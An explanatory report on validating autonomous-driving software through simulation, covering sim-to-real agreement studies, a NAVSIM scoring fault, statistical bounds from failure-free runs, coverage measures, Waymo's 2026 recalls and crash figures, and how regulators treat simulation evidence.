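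About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers tested seven cases on the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of a real car.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Two cases that were unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track. Five of those runs (62.5 per cent) were unsafe, including one collision. Each case failed at least once, so neither was strictly a spurious failure. Of the track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent stayed safe. The one missed failure was in a case where the simulated car stayed 5.85 m away from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 m in one of three track runs.

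The samples are too small to estimate either rate precisely. One failure in the 15 runs of safe cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 32 per cent, if the runs were independent. The researchers also tried a much smaller share of the safe cases (five of nearly 1,270) than of the unsafe ones (two of roughly 26). A crew of about eight needed half a day to set up and another half day for some 25 runs. At that pace, the 1,500 repeated safe runs in the earlier example would take 60 half-days.

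A failure that carries over from simulation to reality may also have a different cause. In one unsafe case, the real car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. In another run of the same case, Apollo detected the dummy, but its planner switched between yielding and overtaking.

To separate the simulator's errors from differences in the set-up, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened on the track and simulated it again, five times per run. The worst deviation between the real and simulated paths was 5 to 11, in metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same case. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The researchers concluded that the simulator reproduced the car's general behaviour, but not closely enough to derive guarantees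 about the real car.

### Agreement on rankings

Developers often only need to know which version of their software is better. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) tested six versions of a driving model in a generated world and on real vehicles. The two rankings largely agreed for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts errors and the other awards points. With only six versions, correlations of this size are compatible with a true magnitude from about 0.1 to almost 1.

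In *PolaRiS* (2025), Jain, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for robot arms that handle objects. They used Gaussian splatting to build simulated versions of real rooms from short videos, then tested several general-purpose control models in six pairs of real and simulated scenes. Each model had 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per scene. The correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

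That agreement depended on first training each model briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other rooms, to adapt it to the look of the simulator. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the models reliably. The researchers combined real movement with simulated images and found that appearance caused most of the gap. They suspect details that people hardly notice, such as slightly different lighting or missing shadows between objects.

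The adjustment makes sense for ranking but is less suited to falsification, because the tester no longer examines the exact model that will control the real robot. The extra training could remove a weakness that the real robot's model has, or add one that it lacks. Jain and colleagues also tried replacing the simulator with an open video model, but it often distorted the scene when the robot touched an object, and it ranked the control models incorrectly.

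### Combining simulated and real results

Instead of trusting a simulator, a tester can use it to make real tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with the control variate described in the section on cost, with real driving now in the place of the expensive simulator. They need n situations with both a real and a simulated result, and k more with only a simulated one. With the best weighting, the variance of the estimate shrinks to this fraction of its original value:

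1 − k / (n + k) × ρ²

Luo and colleagues measured how close a car came to another vehicle on drives through intersections, using n = 138 paired results and k = 781 simulated ones. The correlation ρ between the real and simulated results was 0.995. Adding the simulated results cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9 per cent, which NVIDIA rounds to "up to 83%". Matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 intersections. With these sample sizes, even a perfect simulator could not have cut the variance by more than about 85 per cent, because k / (n + k) is 0.85.

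A poor simulator does not bias the method's result, but it gives the tester almost no benefit. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3 per cent.

These results concern averages, and a high correlation on an average is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose pedestrians step out at distances uniformly distributed between 15 and 45 m ahead of the braking car. Low sun and dark clothing still occur in 10 and 30 per cent of cases. The simulator is exact except that it draws dark coats too light in low sun, so detecting a pedestrian in that case takes 0.6 s in simulation instead of the real 0.9 s.

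The stopping gap depends almost entirely on the step-out distance, which the simulator reproduces. The correlation between simulated and real gaps is therefore 0.998, higher than in Sim2Val's intersections. But the real car hits a pedestrian in about 1 in 430 encounters, and the simulated car never does.

If the tester instead applies the method to the collision rate, the simulator contributes nothing, because its result is "no collision" every time. The estimate then depends entirely on the real encounters. There is a 72 per cent chance that 138 of them would include no collision, in which case the tester would report a rate of zero with an estimated variance of zero. Luo and colleagues state that rare, severe outcomes are not the focus of their method and list them as a direction for future work.

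### A numerical fault that reversed a ranking

The gap between simulation and reality can also come from the program that moves the simulated car. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) audited version 2.2 of the NAVSIM benchmark. They entered a program that drives straight ahead with no information about other road users. Over 12,146 scenes, it scored 79.6 out of 100, compared with 74.0 for a replay of the human drivers and 73.7 for the planner DiffusionDrive.

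Before simulating a planned path, the NAVSIM benchmark recalculates the car's speed along it. With certain versions of the underlying mathematics software, this calculation became unstable. In one example it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of the correct value of about 12.5 m/s. Many simulated cars ended up kilometres from the road.

The second part is a rule, meant to be fair, that excuses the planner from any check the human driver's own path fails, such as staying on the road. The human paths went through the same faulty calculation and failed almost everywhere, so the benchmark excused almost every planner from staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to its lane. The remaining collision checks did little to distinguish good planners from bad ones, because a car placed kilometres away rarely encounters other road users.

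When Wei and colleagues computed the motion directly from the planned positions, the human drivers scored 88.9 and the blind program scored 13.3. On a subset of 450 scenes, replacing only the unstable calculation and keeping the rule for excusing planners also put the blind program last.

Wei and colleagues' finding applies to one way of scoring NAVSIM on the computer they audited, although the fault also appeared in a fresh installation that followed the public instructions. Published results seldom list the versions of the mathematics software used, so they cannot tell how many results the fault affected.

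In falsification, the fault would have turned real failures into passes throughout the scenario space, and nobody has a reason to investigate high scores. Wei and colleagues recommend entering a blind program, which receives no data on other road users, in every such benchmark. If it outranks planners that do receive this data, the scores are not evidence that a planner reacts to traffic.

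## What a search that finds no failure shows

When a test campaign in an accurate simulator finds no failure, what the tester can conclude depends on how they chose the runs. Runs sampled at random from the operating distribution give an upper bound on the failure probability, but a guided search does not, however long it lasts.

### The ceiling that random runs give

The 3/p rule also works backwards. If a system fails at a rate above 3/N, then N random runs will show at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A tester who has seen none can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that

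P(fail) ≤ 3 / N

After 300,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. A system that fails more often than that has at most a 1 in 20 chance of completing every run without a failure. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular car has a failure rate below the limit, which also depends on how safe the tester had reason to think the car was beforehand.

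One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. A tester who sees one collision in 300,000 runs can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 63,000, and would need about 474,000 runs in total, with no second collision, to restore a bound of 1 in 100,000.

For the simulated truck that Warner and colleagues tested, 2,000 random runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the failure rate under the assumed sensor errors.

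The rule requires independent runs, a number of runs fixed in advance, and software that stays the same. Developers can easily break these conditions by testing one version after another. Suppose a team gives ten successive versions 300,000 runs each, and every version fails on average once in 100,000 runs. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will show none. If the team releases that version and reports only its test, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer applies.

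### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for 18 billion runs

*Hoeffding's inequality* is a standard tool for statistical guarantees. It limits how far the average of N independent results, each between 0 and 1, can lie from its true value:

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 1/100,000 gives

N = ln 40 / (2ε²) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰

That is about 61,000 times as many runs as the rule of three needs. The inequality requires so many because it must hold for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where pass-or-fail results vary most. The variance at that rate is 0.25, and measuring the rate to within 1/100,000 takes about 10 billion runs. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the variance is 25,000 times smaller, and about 380,000 runs would give the same precision.

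The rule of three is also for an easier question, which is only whether the failure rate is above a threshold, and it uses the fact that no run failed. The bound that Dietrich and colleagues used accounts for the spread of the results and lies between the two. The table gives the number of failure-free random runs each method needs to put a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, and the time those runs take on one machine at 2 s each.

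| Method | Clean runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 300,000 | 7 days |
| Bound based on the sample variance | 860,000 | 20 days |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 18 billion | 1,170 years |

A tester who applies Hoeffding's inequality to 300,000 runs with no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 400. The inequality is more useful for results that can take any value between fixed limits, such as a driving score from 0 to 1, when the tester knows nothing about how they vary.

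### Why a clean guided search gives no ceiling

A guided search chooses its runs by score, so the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate on the road. The search can also miss a failure that exists by looking in the wrong place. Breach did this in all 30 of its searches after Zhang and colleagues multiplied the speed signal by ten.

If the tester samples from a fixed proposal q instead of adapting to scores, the weights p/q can give an upper bound on the failure rate under p even when no run fails. For example, the proposal in the section on importance sampling draws a close step-out, a low sun and dark clothing half the time each. If 800 runs contain no failure, the failure rate under q is at most 3/800, or 0.375 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying this by the largest weight any run can have gives the upper bound under p.

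For runs with all three conditions the weight is 0.00008, so the tester can put an upper limit of 3 in 10 million on the probability of that collision. For runs with none of them the weight is about 7, and the upper limit on the probability of any failure is 2.6 per cent, seven times the limit from 800 ordinary random runs. Concentrating the search on suspected dangers gives strong evidence about those dangers but weakens the evidence about everything else.

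There is no such simple conversion for a search that keeps changing its proposal, but a tester can measure the search's power by planting failures. Suppose developers deliberately slow the software's detection in one narrow set of conditions, and the search finds the resulting collision in nine attempts out of ten. If the tester had put the chance of a similar failure in the real software at 50 per cent, one search that finds nothing lowers it to 9 per cent. That figure applies only to failures as easy to find as the planted one.

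### Coverage

According to Corso and colleagues, testers run a falsifier until it finds a counterexample or has sufficiently covered the space of possible scenarios. Coverage measures quantify how much of that space the search has covered.

*Dispersion* is the greatest distance from any point in the scenario space to the nearest simulated one. In the example with the sun's direction, the car hits the pedestrian when the sun is between about 33° and 51° to the right. Four runs at −60°, −20°, +20° and +60° have a dispersion of 20°, and all end safely. Thirteen runs in steps of 10° have a dispersion of 5°. No failure region wider than 10° can fit between them, so at least one run must fall in this region, which is about 18° wide.

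Dispersion therefore gives a guarantee only for failure regions above a certain size, and the tester doesn't know in advance how large the failure regions are. The guarantee also becomes impractical as the tester adds parameters, because the number of runs in an evenly spaced grid grows exponentially.

*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the runs are spread. Suppose the tester makes 100 runs with different sun directions and step-out distances. The box that holds the left half of the directions and the nearer half of the distances covers a quarter of the space. If 70 of the runs fall in it, the difference between its share of the runs and its share of the space is 0.45. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all boxes that start from one fixed corner of the space, so a value near zero means an even spread.

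Runs with a low star discrepancy are spread evenly, but they can still leave holes in the parameter space. With d parameters, an empty box can be up to 2^d times as large as the star discrepancy. A star discrepancy of 0.01 therefore allows a hole covering 4 per cent of the space when there are two parameters, and does not rule out a hole of any size when there are 20. A good guided search also has a high star discrepancy, because it deliberately concentrates its runs around suspected failures.

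Both measures use only the test inputs, and evenly spread inputs can produce very similar runs. Suppose the pedestrian walks for ten seconds, and a random draw every half second sets her speed between 0 and 2 m/s. She could end up anywhere from 0 to 20 m away, but the fast and slow half-seconds mostly cancel out, so about 98 per cent of runs leave her between 7 and 13 m away.

Some testers therefore measure what share of the *reachable states* their runs visited, for example by dividing positions and speeds into cells and counting the cells visited. But nobody knows exactly which states a black-box system can reach. If the total includes impossible cells, such as a pedestrian at 60 km/h, coverage will never get near 100 per cent, while a total limited to cells that earlier runs reached may give 100 per cent before every reachable state has been visited.

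Coverage measures describe only the scenario space that the tester declared. If every pedestrian in a campaign wears a light coat, the campaign can reach perfect coverage and still miss a collision that happens only when the coat is dark.

### Estimating the failure modes not yet seen

A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much a sample has missed. Applied to failures, it uses only the number of *singletons*, the failure modes that have turned up exactly once:

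share of the failure probability in unseen modes ≈ singletons / failures

The reasoning is to remove each failure from the sample in turn and check whether its mode still appears among the rest. The mode disappears only if the failure was a singleton, the only one of its mode in the sample, so the share of failures that are singletons estimates how often one more failure would reveal a new mode.

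Suppose 2,000 random runs of the braking car contain 20 collisions. Nine come from slow detection in low sun, five from close step-outs and two from a dirty camera. An umbrella, a ladder, a wet road and a pram cause one each. These four causes seen only once give an estimate that 4/20, or about 20 per cent, of the failure probability lies in modes that nobody has seen. If the developers fix all seven known causes without adding new faults, the car should still fail in about 4 runs out of 2,000, or 1 in 500.

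The estimate can be checked on the car with 1,000 equally rare failure modes. In 10,000 runs it fails about 100 times, and about 90 of those failures come from modes seen only once. The estimate is therefore that about 90 per cent of failures come from modes not yet seen, which agrees with the earlier result that fixing every mode seen removes only about a tenth of the failures.

The method assumes independent runs from the operating distribution and software that does not change, so it does not apply to failures from a guided search. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort failures into modes. If they split the nine slow-detection collisions into nine modes by coat colour, the number of singletons rises from 4 to 13 and the estimate from 20 to 65 per cent. The method does not estimate how many modes are missing or how harmful they are.

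A campaign without failures has no singletons to count, but the tester can count behaviours instead, such as the sequences of states that Wehbe and Bak recorded. If 40 sequences appeared only once in 10,000 clean runs, the next run has about a 0.4 per cent chance of showing a new one, which may or may not be dangerous.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

In February 2026 Waymo said its robotaxis had driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million driverless miles on the road. It said the software masters complex situations in simulation long before encountering them in traffic. The examples from its new world model included the flooded cul-de-sac mentioned earlier.

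If Waymo had drawn a billion simulated miles at random from the operating distribution and a type of failure had never occurred in them, the rule of three would put that failure's rate below 3 per billion miles with 95% confidence. Outsiders cannot calculate such a bound because the announcement does not include how Waymo chooses its simulated miles, how many repeat known scenes or how many end in failure.

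On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Storms in San Antonio swept the car away, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood.

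A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was specific to higher-speed roads (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Waymo later paused service in Atlanta after another car drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*, 2026).

The second recall, in June, concerned closed construction zones on freeways and covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 events:

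- six in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones;
- seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, in which cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June every driverless vehicle had new software.

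*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and at the end of November it still had no final remedy for closed lanes.

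Twelve of the 13 events in the June recall happened on two days. Every car runs the same software, so when several encounter the same closure, they are likely to make the same mistake. The rule of three assumes independent trials, and a fleet's driving includes far fewer of these than you would expect from its mileage. A million trips without a failure on familiar streets are weak evidence about how the cars will handle a closure that none of them has encountered.

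Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both filings and did not mention simulation. It may never have simulated a flooded 40 mph road, or it may have simulated one and seen the car stop, or seen the car drive on and judged the risk acceptable. The public record is consistent with all three, so the recalls are not evidence that simulation caused the failures or should have caught them. They do show that failure modes remained after billions of simulated miles.

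### Waymo's crash record

By Waymo's own figures, the same fleet has far fewer crashes, regardless of fault, than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same areas. The figures cover over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Fewer than the human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% |
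| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |

A reduction of 55 crashes, or 95 per cent, implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Because three is a small count, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even at 8.8, the reduction would be 85 per cent, if the benchmark is right.

Quartz (2026) reported that the research behind such comparisons has been peer-reviewed, but that analysts see a limitation in the cars driving only on urban roads mapped in advance. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Waymo described the human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so those benchmarks are a poor guide to freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened.

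The crash figures and the recalls are compatible, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous failure mode that human drivers rarely share. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, although the next car to do so might hit a worker.

### How regulators treat simulation

UN and European Union rules require a manufacturer to get approval before selling a vehicle with automated driving, and both accept simulation as part of the evidence, under certain conditions. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results match physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the track tests that the regulation prescribes. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated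 driving, under which the manufacturer presents a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, includes a procedure for judging whether a simulator is credible. It covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how competent its users are, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. This addresses the simulation gap directly but gives limited protection against rare errors. If simulator and track agree in all 30 comparisons, then by the rule of three they could still disagree in almost 10 per cent of cases.

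The EU regulation also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To support that figure through driving alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance in Waymo's crash record. No developer can drive that far before approval, so manufacturers need other evidence, and simulation is an obvious candidate.

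The United States has no federal approval step for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, which include no test of how well an automated system drives. In voluntary guidance from 2017, NHTSA encourages developers to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, but sets no standard for the simulator. The agency mostly acts after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The recall form that Waymo filled in has fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy, but none for how the manufacturer had tested the software.

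NHTSA checks whether remedies work. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether a Waymo update from late 2025 had failed to keep cars from passing stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

States can go further, and California approved stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV will keep Waymo's robotaxis off freeways until the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways in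 the meantime with specialists behind the wheel.
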